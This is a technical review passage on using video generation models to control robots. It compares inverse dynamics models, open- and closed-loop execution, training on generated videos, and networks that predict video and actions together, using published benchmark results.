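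Feng and colleagues also read the action from one frame, but their IDM for Vidar first learns which pixels to throw away. A network $U$ gives each pixel of the frame $x$ a value between 0 and 1, rounding turns these values into a stencil $m$, and a second network $R$ predicts the action from what remains:

$$m = U(x), \qquad \hat{a} = R\big(\mathrm{Round}(m)\odot x\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \ell(\hat{a}-a) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

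The last term penalizes every kept pixel, so the loss is lowest when the model keeps the arms and drops the computers on the desk behind them. Nobody has to outline the arms by hand. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training the software passes gradients through that step unchanged.

On test frames, this masked IDM was correct 49.0% of the time and the ResNet 24.3%, although both reached 99.9% in training. The masked IDM also did better on the robot, where Feng and colleagues kept the same video generator and swapped only the IDM.

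| Success rate (%) | Familiar tasks and background | New tasks | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidar with ResNet IDM | 59.1 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Vidar with masked IDM | 68.2 | 66.7 | 55.6 |

There seem to have been few trials (66.7% and 26.7% would fit 10 and 4 successes out of 15), but the gap on new tasks is wide. When a robot fails at a new task, the cause may well be a bad IDM rather than a bad video.

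Software can also find a robot's joint angles by search instead of predicting them. In *Differentiable Robot Rendering*, Liu, Canberk and colleagues (2024) used simulated pictures of 10,000 poses from 12 viewpoints to build a model that draws a given robot in any pose. Every step from joint angles to pixels is differentiable, so the software can start with a guess and adjust the angles until the drawing matches the real or generated frame. On recordings from three cameras, the joint-angle error was 13% to 44% lower than with the previous best method. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a video generator on 100 robot episodes and demonstrated recovering actions from its output this way, but they reported no success rate. The method needs no recorded commands, but it has to run an optimisation for every video.

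### The Jacobian IDM

The IDM in VERA, from May 2026, combines motion tracking with a learned model of the robot. It relies on an old idea from robotics. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives, for a small change in each joint, how far a point on the robot moves. Engineers normally calculate it in three dimensions from the arm's measurements. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* has a network estimate it in the image, for every pixel, from one picture of the robot:

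$$\underbrace{\delta p}_{\text{pixel motion}} = \; J_\theta(p, o)\; \underbrace{\delta a}_{\text{action change}}$$

For a robot with $n$ command values, $J_\theta(p,o)$ is a matrix with 2 rows, for horizontal and vertical motion, and $n$ columns. It is a forward model because it maps actions to motion. To train it, the developers take two recorded frames and the command between them, measure the optical flow with an existing tracker, and penalise the difference between the measured flow and the flow that $J_\theta$ predicts. A second loss term, weighted 0.3, penalises errors in the action recovered by running the calculation backwards.

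Running it backwards is how the robot gets its commands. The software measures the optical flow $v(p)$ between two generated frames and finds the action change that explains it best:

$$\widehat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_p \big\| J_\theta(p,o)\,\delta a - v(p) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|\delta a\|^2 = \left(\mathbf{J}^\top \mathbf{J} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \mathbf{J}^\top \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{J}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ stack the matrices and flows of all the pixels. The $\lambda$ term favours small actions and keeps the solution finite when the image contains little information about a joint.

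Suppose that a robot has two joints and that the software tracks one pixel at its fingertip, with $\lambda = 0$. Turning the first joint moves the pixel sideways at 40 pixels per radian. Turning the second moves it sideways at 10 and vertically at 20. In the generated video the pixel moves 5 pixels sideways and 2 vertically, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} 40 & 10 \\ 0 & 20 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta a_1 \\ \delta a_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

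The second row gives $\delta a_2 = 2/20 = 0.1$ radian, and the first then gives $\delta a_1 = (5-1)/40 = 0.1$ radian.

Suppose the generator draws the fingertip one pixel too far to the side, so that the motion is $(6, 2)$. The value computed for the first joint becomes $(6-1)/40 = 0.125$ radian, an error of 0.025. At the end of an arm 0.7 metres long, that is about 1.8 centimetres, enough to miss the handle of a cup. A real system uses thousands of pixels, so independent errors largely cancel. But if the generator draws the whole forearm one pixel too far over, every pixel on it has the same error and averaging doesn't help. VERA's pictures are only 128 by 192 pixels for each camera on the real arm, so one pixel can cover a fairly large area of the table.

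The regularisation also shrinks the estimates. With $\lambda = 100$, the original motion $(5, 2)$ gives about $(0.098, 0.085)$ instead of $(0.1, 0.1)$. The second joint's estimate shrinks more because that joint moves the pixel less, so the evidence about it is weaker.

A direct regressor has to learn how pairs of frames correspond to commands, while the Jacobian network only has to learn how the robot in one picture would move in response to a command. The command is then computed algebraically. This approach should need less data and help most on robots with many joints. In a toy experiment with a simulated two-dimensional finger, the Jacobian IDM needed about half as much data as the direct regressors when the finger had five joints, and it was the only design whose reconstructed motion stayed accurate as the number of joints grew.

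VERA then compared its IDM with a UniPi-style regressor on three simulated robots. Both used the same video planner and image encoder and had the same number of parameters. The paper also measured how well each IDM recovered recorded actions from recorded frames, and for this test it added a regressor that receives one frame plus the optical flow.

| | Panda arm | 16-joint hand | Planar pushing |
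|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, UniPi-style regressor (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.4 |
| Tasks completed, Jacobian IDM (%) | 94.0 | 70.0 | 92.5 |
| Action error, UniPi-style regressor | 0.38 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Action error, regressor with optical flow | 0.09 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| Action error, Jacobian IDM | 0.19 | 0.031 | 0.046 |

Even a crude IDM does reasonably well on the planar task, where a round pusher that moves in only two directions has to push a T-shaped block into position. On the arm and the hand, the robot works only with the stronger IDM, even though the planner's videos are equally good with either one.

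The paper attributes the gain to the Jacobian. That fits the results for the hand and the finger, but not those for the Panda, where the regressor with optical flow had less than half the Jacobian IDM's error. The comparison of completed tasks omits that regressor, so optical flow may explain much of the Panda's rise from 0% to 94%. Running the flow regressor on the robot would test this.

### Training on movement without a goal

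Because an IDM can learn from movement without a goal, a robot can in principle record the training data by itself overnight. Random movements make poor data, though. Tan and colleagues found that arms sent to random joint angles collided with each other, left the camera's view and kept returning to the same regions.

AnyPos chooses gripper positions instead of joint angles. It divides the reachable space into small cells and picks targets that cover them evenly, from near the middle outwards. A policy trained in simulation, with penalties for collisions and for exceeding joint limits, converts each target into joint angles. For two arms, AnyPos puts a dividing plane at a random position between them, picks each gripper's target on its own side, and picks again if the arms would still come too close. It sets the wrist joints at random to vary the grippers' orientations. While the robot moves,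 a safety layer limits how fast the commands can change, keeps a minimum distance and monitors the motor currents.

The robot recorded 610,000 pairs of images and actions in about ten hours without an operator, while people spent 16 hours over two days recording 33,000 pairs by remote control. Tan and colleagues trained the same IDM on each set and tested it by replay. In this test, an operator performs a task, the researchers put the objects back, and the robot has to repeat the task using only the actions that the IDM recovers from the video. The IDM trained on the robot's goal-free data succeeded 92.6% of the time, and the one trained on human data succeeded 59.3% of the time.

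Oddly, both were about 57% accurate on the test frames, and the human data gave a lower average error. Tan and colleagues attribute the replay result to even coverage of the workspace. That is plausible, but the goal-free set was also 18 times larger, and the comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from that of size. Either way, the goal-free set is practical because the robot can collect it by itself. Tan and colleagues also say that 57% accuracy can produce 93% success because only a few moments in a task need high precision.

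Generated videos are a harder test than recorded ones. Using videos from a fine-tuned generator, the AnyPos robot worked in front of unfamiliar backgrounds and put bread into a steam basket in every trial. It succeeded 60% of the time at moving apples to a fruit basket and at wiping a table. Tan and colleagues attributed most of the failures to imprecise videos. They reached a similar conclusion in simulation, where the success rate on 17 RoboTwin tasks was 97.1% with recorded videos and 88.2% with generated ones, although the IDM in that experiment had trained on demonstrations of the tasks.

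An IDM's training data affects whether a robot's success can be credited to the video model. Suppose developers train an IDM on demonstrations of cups being placed on plates. Whenever the gripper is around the cup in those recordings, the next command is "close", so the network can learn to output "close" from the current frame alone, even if the generated frame is blurred or wrong. Part of the IDM has then become a policy, and the robot's success no longer shows that the video contained the plan. An IDM trained only on goal-free data has no task demonstrations to learn from, so if the robot still picks the right object and does the steps in the right order, that information came from the video.

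Few published results meet this standard. The AnyPos tests on the real robot do, although the generator had trained on robot demonstrations. Vidar's masked IDM doesn't, because it learned from the same 20 minutes of demonstrations as the video model. VERA's IDMs learned mostly from recordings of tasks, even though its paper presents self-generated data as an advantage of the approach. For the simulated hand, the developers added 401 episodes of random motion to 2,126 episodes of cube turning.

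In *IRIS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much goal-free data adds to task demonstrations. They first tested an IDM without any generated video. They trained it on 30 demonstrations for each of the ten long tasks in LIBERO, then gave it the true future frames from recorded successes. The robot succeeded 76.7% of the time on the 30 starting arrangements used in training and 19.5% of the time on 20 others. The frames always showed a real success, so bad video can't explain the drop.

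They then trained the same IDM on random motion before the demonstrations. With recorded frames, success on the unfamiliar arrangements rose from 19.5% to 56.5%. With generated frames, it rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Generated frames have an advantage because the planner starts again from the current picture, while recorded frames arrive on a fixed schedule and no longer match the robot's situation if it has fallen behind or drifted off course. The planner had also trained on videos of the "unfamiliar" arrangements, which probably raised the success rates with generated frames somewhat.

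Random motion data helps most when demonstrations are scarce. When Zhang and colleagues used 2% of the LIBERO demonstrations, adding random motion raised success by 64.7 points. The gain fell to 38.0 points with 10% of the demonstrations and 2.7 with the full set. When demonstrations were scarce, random motion recorded in one group of LIBERO scenes also helped in the others, so it may not be necessary to record new data for every scene.

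IRIS also avoids predicting a wrist camera's future frames, which is difficult. During training on random motion, the IDM receives the future frames from both the side and wrist cameras. During training on demonstrations, the researchers blank out the future wrist frame. On the robot, the IDM uses the planner's generated side view of what should happen next and a live wrist view of what is happening now.

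On five real tasks with 30 trials each, including block insertion and hanging a mug, IRIS succeeded 75.3% of the time. The rate was 62.0% without training on random motion and 56.0% without the wrist camera. The wrist camera helped most where the side view was partly blocked, raising the success rate by 33 percentage points when the robot had to put a lemon on a half-hidden plate.

However, the final IDM in IRIS was trained on demonstrations of all five tasks and receives two live camera images, so it could predict much of the next action without the generated frame. GVF-TAPE, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, gives better evidence of how much the video contributes. Its pose estimator, trained on random robot motion, finds the gripper's pose in the generated frames, and a controller follows those poses. Without any action-labelled demonstrations, GVF-TAPE completed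 95.5% of trials in the LIBERO group that varies scene layout, 86.7% in the group that varies objects and 66.8% in the group that varies the goal. This suggests that a generated video can contain most of what the robot needs for simple tabletop tasks. IRIS scored 90.1% on the goal group with a fifth of the demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues attribute GVF-TAPE's weaker result there to hidden objects and contact.

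### What the frames leave out

Force is the clearest example of something the camera doesn't record. A position-controlled gripper squeezes a cup because its commanded opening is narrower than the cup, but the frame shows only where the fingers stopped. If an IDM outputs that observed position as the command, the fingers touch the cup without pressing on it. If the demonstrations are labeled with the commands the operator sent, the network can learn that fingers around a cup usually go with a tighter command, which can partly hide the problem. But that tighter command is a guess based on the training data, and it works only for typical cups.

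The Jacobian IDM works especially poorly when contact produces no visible motion. If an extra squeeze moves no pixels, the gripper's column in $\mathbf{J}$ is zero, and the regularised inversion then sets the gripper's change to exactly zero. VERA's paper lists transitions with little visible motion among its limitations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied the spacing of the generated frames. Success changed by less than three points when the frames were three, five or eight steps apart, but fell to 33.1% when they were one step apart. They suggest that nearly identical frames carry weak cues about motion, and that using more frames gives errors more chances to build up. Movement straight towards a camera is also hard to measure because it produces little visible motion, which is one argument for using several cameras.

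An arm can also leave the picture or disappear behind an object. In *StableIDM*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied this with a single camera and recordings from AgiBot-World. They called a frame heavily truncated if the arms filled less than 15% of it. On such frames, the average error of every IDM they tested was more than twice as high as on the rest.

To handle frames that show only part of a robot's arm, StableIDM first removes the background with a segmentation model. It then collects features along four directions, assuming that the missing part of the arm lies roughly in line with the visible part. Finally, it uses a short history of earlier frames, in which more of the arm may have been visible. On heavily truncated frames, StableIDM's predictions were accurate 30.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Vidar's IDM, the best of the other models. When a real robot replayed actions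 from recorded videos, it succeeded in 47.4% of trials with StableIDM and 37.7% with Vidar's IDM. With generated videos, the robot grasped the object 53.8% of the time using StableIDM and 42.3% using AnyPos.

These are real improvements, but failing half of the replays is still poor performance. AnyPos scored only 36.1% in the replay test, far below the 92.6% that its developers measured. The tasks and the robot were different, and AnyPos had one camera instead of its usual three, two of which are on the wrists. AnyPos also needs new training data for every new robot or camera viewpoint.

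When several actions look the same, an IDM that outputs a probability distribution, as in IRIS, can draw one of them, but it can't tell from the frames which one the rest of the task requires. Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2016 that forward models don't have this problem, because a given state and action lead to one next state, apart from noise. In their simulations, training a forward model alongside the inverse one improved the robot's pokes with 10,000 or 20,000 examples but made little difference with 100,000. With more data, the inverse model learned what the forward model had supplied, but it still couldn't distinguish actions that look identical.

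An IDM can also follow a video in which an object moves without a cause. In one LIBERO task, the planner in IRIS generated a video of a bowl rising before the robot's fingers had closed on it. The IDM followed the frames, and the robot succeeded 31% of the time, compared with an average of 97.4% on the other nine tasks in the group.

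## Executing the generated video on a robot, and training policies from it

A robot that starts following a faulty video can still finish the task if the software gets new camera images soon enough and generates a better video. Closed-loop execution makes this possible because the robot carries out only the beginning of each video before the software generates a new one from the current images. Open-loop systems such as UniPi can't correct a faulty video this way because the robot carries out the whole video first.

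### Carrying out the whole video

Developers use open-loop execution mainly because generating video is slow. *GenVid2Robot* (2026) reports one trial in which 420.5 seconds passed before the robot moved. Generating the 153-frame video took 185.5 seconds, and finding the parts of the object to track, using a vision-language model, took 224.8 seconds. The other steps, including tracking the points and choosing a grasp, took about ten seconds.

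Nothing can correct a bad video once the robot starts moving, so it helps to check the video beforehand. GenVid2Robot filters out tracked motion that doesn't fit a rigid object. On four tasks, the filter raised success rates from 60–80% to 80–90%.

How fast errors build up depends partly on the robot's command format. VERA's real arm receives displacements, so an error in one command shifts every later position. If each command is off by one millimetre in the same direction, the gripper is six centimetres off after 60 commands. If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel and typically total about eight millimetres. Errors don't add up this way on a robot that receives absolute joint positions, such as the one in AnyPos, because each command specifies a complete pose. But that robot will still reach for where the cup was in the video, even if someone has moved it.

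### 1X's humanoid

1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) describes a commercial open-loop system for NEO, the company's humanoid home robot. 1X took a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it on 900 hours of first-person human video, then on 70 hours of NEO's recordings. More than 98% of the robot recordings show NEO picking things up or putting them down. The IDM learned from 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random play and motions with no purpose. It compares frames eight apart, and the software averages its output over overlapping windows to smooth the motion.

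Generating five seconds of video takes 11 seconds on several GPUs, and recovering the actions takes another second. NEO then executes all five seconds of actions.

1X chose between versions of the generator partly by running the IDM on their videos and measuring how far the recovered actions were from those in a real recording. This is a sensible test because a video can look right and still produce the wrong motion.

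1X tested the robot 30 times on each task, including ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and using a watering can. Pouring cereal and drawing remained difficult. 1X also compared the full system with versions trained without the human video or without detailed captions. All versions did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, the only task in that comparison that resembled the robot data, but only the full version ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish. Human video therefore seems to matter most for tasks missing from the robot's own recordings, although the trials weren't blind.

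When the instruction was to pull a tissue from a box, the generator sometimes produced a video of NEO picking up the whole box. Executing a visibly bad video almost never worked, so 1X tried generating eight videos and executing the best one. Success rose from 30% to 45%. 1X doesn't give the number of attempts, but it can't have been 30, because 45% of 30 isn't a whole number. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 20, which would mean three extra successes.

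If the best of eight videos is nearly always a good one, then NEO failed about half the time even with a good video. In one type of failure 1X describes, the video shows a successful grasp but the robot reaches too far or not far enough. The company attributes this to pretraining on single-camera video, which results in a model that represents depth poorly.

1X doesn't say which generator it started from or how many GPUs it uses. It compares its system only with other versions of that system. A comparison with a VLA trained on the same robot recordings would have shown how much the video generator adds.

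### Replanning from new pictures

In each cycle of VERA's closed loop, the planner generates $M=16$ future frames. Starting from the current camera frame, the IDM converts only the first $K=4$ of these into an action chunk. After the robot executes the chunk, the software adds the new camera frames to the history and the planner generates again.

The other 12 frames are never turned into pictures, because the software decodes only the latents it is about to use. Generating them is still useful because the planner has to predict where the first four frames are leading. But in tests of VERA with different settings, predicting further ahead helped little once the robot was replanning often. Too short a history made long tasks less coherent.

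New camera images let the robot recover from mistakes that no earlier generated video showed. *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates future views from a camera fixed to the robot's wrist and estimates how that camera moves, which determines how the gripper has to move. In one example, the robot closed its gripper too early and knocked a block aside. The system generated a new approach from the new view, and the robot reopened its gripper and picked up the block from its new position.

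Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 tasks with ten trials each. Average success was 72.5% on one robot, 52.5% on another and 50.0% on a third. The first robot had an advantage because the researchers had adapted its video generator using recordings of the test tasks. The generator for the other two had no such training, so their success rates of about 50% are a better guide to how the system handles a new setup.

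### Choosing how much to execute

A small $K$ gives errors less time to build up, but it means generating video more often. Let $\delta$ be the time needed to generate a video and recover the actions, and let $T_K$ be the time the robot takes to perform $K$ frames. If the robot waits during the computation, the share of time it spends moving is

$$\frac{T_K}{T_K+\delta}$$

and the last action in each chunk relies on a picture that is $T_K+\delta$ old.

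Suppose generation takes two seconds and the video runs at eight frames per second. With $K=4$, the robot moves for half a second at a time, which is 20% of the total time, and its last action relies on an image 2.5 seconds old. With $K=16$, it moves 50% of the time, but its last action relies on an image four seconds old. By the same calculation, if NEO generated one five-second video after another, it would move 29% of the time, and its last action in each video would rely on an image 17 seconds old.

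The robot can avoid waiting through asynchronous execution, in which the software computes the next chunk while the current one is running. This works without gaps only if $\delta$ is no longer than $T_K$. It also creates another problem, which *FutureRTC* (2026) describes for VLAs. By the time the new chunk is ready, the robot has moved from its position in the image the model used, so the new chunk may begin with a jerk.

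Very short chunks also make the motion less smooth, because the video generator samples one of many possible futures each time. If a gripper could pass an obstacle on either side, one sample may go left and the next right. Executing a longer stretch of one video commits the robot to a side. In VERA's experiments, success first rose with chunk length because the motion became smoother, then fell as errors in contact and visual tracking accumulated. VERA therefore uses an intermediate length.

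Experiments on VLAs, which face the same choice, show a similar pattern. In *REACT* (2026), a robot kept pouring rice after the level had passed the target mark because it was still executing a long chunk based on an old picture. Simply shortening the chunk made the policy fail in other ways. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) found that the best chunk length depends on the particular trained model, and that short chunks help more when execution is asynchronous. In its conveyor-belt tests, the PUMA policy failed with short chunks when the robot paused to compute each one, but succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with every chunk length when the robot computed while moving.

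Rhoda AI runs a video planner much faster than 1X does. According to The Robot Report, its Direct Video Action system generates a future, converts it into actions, executes them and observes the scene again every few hundred milliseconds. At that speed, a robot can respond to an object that slips. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* cites Rhoda's work on long two-handed tasks as encouraging evidence that keeping the planner and the IDM separate can work in real deployments. Rhoda's architecture is proprietary, and the cycle time and the company's figure of 20 hours of robot data for a new task don't measure how often the robot succeeds.

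*X-World* (2026) reports a still shorter delay of 91 milliseconds on one H100 GPU. The model takes 46 milliseconds and sending data over the network takes 32, so a faster model would remove only part of the delay. X-World passes the video model's internal features to a neural network that outputs actions, so it doesn't have to produce a finished video.

| System | Computing time | What the robot receives |
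|---|---|---|
| GenVid2Robot | 420.5 s | motion for a whole task |
| Vidar | about 25 s for the video | 7.5 s of motion |
| 1X | 12 s | 5 s of motion |
| Rhoda AI | a few hundred ms per cycle | the next actions |
| X-World | 0.091 s | the next actions |

These systems run on different hardware, so the table compares the robots' delays in practice, not the efficiency of the models. VERA is missing because its paper doesn't give a computing time.

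### VERA on a real arm

VERA's developers tested it on a Panda arm in a scene that neither the planner nor the IDM had been trained on, with cameras in improvised positions. From the same starting image, the planner generated a different video for each instruction to approach a cup, a toy brick or a tennis ball. A single planner trained on recordings of both the arm and a 16-joint hand could control either one, with a separate IDM for each. When a robot had fewer cameras, the developers filled the missing views with blank images.

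VERA succeeded 60% of the time on simple instructions to push or pick up a particular object, compared with 90% for DreamZero, a world action model, and 30% for π0.5, a VLA. All three had been trained on DROID.

π0.5 often ignored the instruction and went to the wrong object. VERA's failures were different. In the failed runs, *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reports, the generated futures consistently showed the robot completing the task, but the recovered actions didn't reproduce the motion accurately enough. In other words, VERA's planner had usually identified the right object and shown what to do with it, and the IDM was the weak point.

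This kind of diagnosis is easier when a system generates a video that people can watch. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, notes that failures are hard to trace in policies that go more directly from video features to actions, because the fault could lie in the prediction, the features, the action decoder or the length of the chunk. But watching VERA's video can only show that the plan was broadly right, because a person who sees the gripper reach the correct button may not notice that the generated arm is a centimetre out of place.

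The results were different on harder instructions. Some of these identified the target by its location, such as the button on top of the paper, and others required comparing objects, such as pushing the button that matched the colour of a wrench. DreamZero and π0.5 often went to the wrong object, while VERA did substantially better.

In another test, a wall hid a blue button from two of the three cameras, and an orange button served as a distractor. VERA generated a path around the wall and pressed the blue button. DreamZero failed. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* traces the failure to DreamZero's generated video, which stopped before the robot reached the button, so better translation into actions would not have helped.

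VERA's developers suggest that training one network to predict both video and actions weakens the visual reasoning it learned from video, and that a separate IDM avoids this. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out another, because VERA's planner started from Large Video Planner, whose extra training may also have helped with unfamiliar instructions. A fairer test would start both designs from the same video model and train them on the same recordings.

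The test suite was also small, and VERA's own developers designed it. The three success rates on simple instructions are consistent with as few as ten attempts per system. If there were only ten, DreamZero succeeded three more times than VERA, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. The hidden-button test used a single scene. The comparison is therefore mainly useful for showing how each system failed, and is only weak evidence about which is best.

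### Training an ordinary policy on generated videos

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a video generator beforehand to make training data, instead of running it in the control loop, because the best generators were too slow to run alongside a robot policy in real time.

DreamGen first fine-tunes a video generator, usually Wan 2.1, on recordings of the target robot. By default, it trains only a small set of added weights, which helps the generator keep what it learned from internet video. Given a starting image and an instruction, the generator then produces many videos of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) labels these videos with actions. It takes two frames and predicts the whole sequence of actions between them, then moves forward one frame and repeats. Finally, an ordinary policy is trained on the labelled videos, which the paper calls neural trajectories.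 The videos contain no joint readings, so the policy receives zeros in their place.

Jang and colleagues' most interesting experiment tests whether a robot can learn an action nobody has demonstrated on it. They fine-tuned the generator on 2,884 recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down. They then generated 50 videos for each of 14 tasks involving other actions, and trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1 policy on those videos alone. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the original pick-and-place recordings.

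| Score on selected tasks (%) | Pick-and-place recordings | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a keyboard | 0 | 90 |
| Water flowers | 50 | 95 |
| Use a vacuum cleaner | 0 | 55 |
| Pour water | 40 | 55 |
| Open a microwave | 0 | 23 |
| Close a lunchbox | 0 | 10 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 11.2 | 43.2 |

The scores include partial credit. In the pouring task, for example, picking up the bottle earns half a point, which explains how a policy trained only on pick-and-place could score 40%.

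The same method also worked in environments where the robot had no recorded demonstrations. The researchers generated the training videos from a starting image of each new environment. Across 13 tasks, the average success rate rose from 0% to 28.5%. Some tasks were variations on pick-and-place, while others, such as using a whisk, also required new actions.

This is fairly strong evidence that the generator supplied information about the new actions. The IDM was trained only on pick-and-place recordings, as NVIDIA also notes on the project's website, so it can't have learned pouring from a demonstration. GR00T N1 had its own pretraining, but it scored far lower without the generated videos.

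The generator still needed recordings of the robot before it could make useful videos. In a separate benchmark, Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether generated videos followed 47 instructions for new behaviours. Videos from the original Wan 2.1 followed none of the instructions, and those from the fine-tuned version followed 72.3%.

Generated videos also helped when the team had 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task. Adding the videos raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on four GR1 tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two with a cheaper arm. In the simulated RoboCasa benchmark, a policy trained only on generated videos succeeded 20.6% of the time. When the researchers combined real and generated data, each doubling of the number of generated videos raised success by roughly the same amount.

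Those doublings require a lot of computation. Jang and colleagues used 1,500 L40 GPUs for 54 hours to make 240,000 samples for RoboCasa, or about 20 minutes of GPU time per sample. But the videos are generated before deployment, so the finished policy can run at its normal speed and act on current camera images.

Generating videos in advance also leaves time to remove bad ones. *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to tasks where touch matters, such as picking up an egg and plugging in a charger. Its generator produces touch-sensor readings along with the video. The software then checks that the motion is plausible, that the contact force suits the task, and that the touch readings start and stop when contact does in the video.

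Across four policies and five real tasks, average success was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone. Adding unchecked generated data raised it only to 22.9%, while adding the same amount of checked data raised it to 33.8%. In another test with one of the policies, Wang and colleagues used four times as much checked data as real data, and success rose from 33.0% to 67.0%. These results suggest that the quality of generated demonstrations matters at least as much as their quantity.

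The offline route gives up some of the flexibility of a video planner. VERA can generate a video for a new request immediately, while a DreamGen policy can rely only on what it learned in training. To teach it a new behaviour, someone has to take starting pictures, generate and label the videos, and train the policy again. DreamGen's developers also have to repeat most of this work to benefit from a better video generator, whereas VERA's developers can replace the planner and keep the IDM.

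## Networks that predict video and actions together

VERA has this flexibility because its two networks exchange only frames. Many other groups give up that flexibility and build world action models, usually by adding a few parts to a pretrained video generator so that it predicts actions as well as frames. In 2026, image and video companies turned their own generators into the robot policies FLUX 3 Action and Praxis-1.

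### Why many groups dropped the separate IDM

*VidMan* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for dropping the separate inverse dynamics model (IDM). A separate IDM has to wait until the generator has finished denoising. Its actions also depend on the accuracy of the decoded pixels, even though most of them, such as those showing the wall, don't matter for the action. And an IDM that starts from random weights uses none of the knowledge in the generator's weights. *TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that errors compound when one network works from another's output.

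A generator also contains information about the future before it finishes a picture. A video transformer divides every frame, including those it has yet to generate, into small patches. It represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token and updates all the tokens layer by layer. The values between the input and the output are the network's hidden features. In *Video Prediction Policy*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a video generator for a single denoising step on pure noise. The resulting video was unclear but showed roughly how the scene would change.

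Through attention, each token takes in a weighted mix of information from the others, and a mask determines which ones it can attend to. World action models differ mainly in what the action tokens can attend to, and at what stage of denoising.

### An action head fed by hidden features

Wen and colleagues built VidMan from Open-Sora, an openly available video generator. They first trained it to predict robot video, then added a small adapter after every layer, through which a set of learned action tokens reads that layer's features. The generator runs only once, on pure noise, so the action tokens can read features of the current scene and the future frames but never a finished predicted frame. A small diffusion network called the action head then turns the final action tokens into 10 or 12 commands.

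Video Prediction Policy uses a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. Hu and colleagues adapted the generator with about 194,000 clips of people and 179,000 of robots, then froze it. The policy combines features from several of the generator's layers and compresses them into a fixed number of tokens. The action head takes these tokens and the instruction as input.

VidMan and Video Prediction Policy both report results on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before failing. VidMan averaged 3.42 and Video Prediction Policy 4.33, while a version of UniPi averaged 0.92. The systems also used different generators and training videos, so coupling video and action prediction may not explain the whole gap. Video Prediction Policy still averaged 3.25 when trained on a tenth of the labelled demonstrations.

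In Video Policy, the system in *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, the action network uses features from five layers of the video model at each of 30 denoising steps, so the system generates the video and the actions in parallel. In the late steps, the action network can use features from a nearly finished video, but generating 25 frames takes about nine seconds on an A100 GPU.

Video Policy tested on RoboCasa whether training on actions should be allowed to change the video generator. Success was 63% when the generator was trained on video first and then frozen, and 57% when everything was trained on video and actions at once. Without any training on RoboCasa video, success was only 9%. The two-stage version got twice as many training steps in total, which may explain some of its six-point lead over joint training.

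VidMan's results agree only in part. Wen and colleagues also found it better to learn video first, since continuing to train on video during the action stage lowered the CALVIN score from 3.42 to 2.70. But freezing the generator also lowered the score, to 2.98. Their best version used the action loss to update the generator's weights.

Two other experiments with Video Policy suggest that its action network uses what the generator has learned about the future. In the first, the action network always predicted 1.6 seconds of actions, but the developers varied how far ahead the generator learned to predict. Longer video prediction raised success, especially on tasks where the test scenes differed from the training scenes. In the second, the generator trained on videos of all 24 tasks, while the action network trained on only 12. The robot could still do many of the other 12, whereas an ordinary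 policy trained on the same 12 tasks transferred very little.

### Denoising video and actions together

A closer coupling puts noisy actions next to the noisy video and has one network clean up both. With $z$ for the video, $a$ for the actions, and the subscripts 1, 0 and $s$ for recorded data, noise and their mixture, the combined flow-matching loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\big\| u^{a}_\theta(a_s, z_s, s, c) - (a_1 - a_0) \big\|^2}_{\text{action loss}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\big\| u^{z}_\theta(z_s, a_s, s, c) - (z_1 - z_0) \big\|^2}_{\text{video loss}}$$

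The weight $\lambda$ sets how much video prediction counts in training. If it is zero, the result is an ordinary policy initialized from a video generator. Collins and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and use a mask that lets action tokens read video tokens but not the reverse, so that the actions can't disturb the pretrained video pathway.

How strongly each loss changes the weights depends on the size of its gradient as well as on $\lambda$, and the two gradients can differ greatly. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) measured this in a policy that reads a video model's hidden features. Training beforehand on video from the target setting cut the video loss 33.9-fold and its gradient by 95.2%, while the action loss's gradient in the video model kept 96.0% of its size. The action gradient therefore became about 20 times larger relative to the video gradient, with $\lambda$ unchanged.

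*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, encodes actions, robot poses and value estimates as latent frames in a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos video model, without adding any new parts to the model. It rescales the numbers in an action chunk and repeats them until they fill one latent frame. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has 11 latent frames: a blank one, the robot's current pose, three current images, the actions, the future pose, three future images and a value, which estimates how likely the task is to succeed. The network denoises the unknown frames together, so the partly denoised future images can influence the actions. These images show only the moment when the chunk ends.

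Cosmos Policy succeeded 98.5% of the time on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, and averaged 93.6% on real two-armed tasks. It can also generate several action chunks, predict where each would lead and execute the one with the highest value. After the model was trained further on the robot's own attempts, choosing actions this way raised task completion by 12.5 points on two difficult real tasks. *From Video to Control* notes, however, that feasibility, contact and safety stay hidden inside the latent sequence, so developers need to add a way to check them.

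### DreamZero

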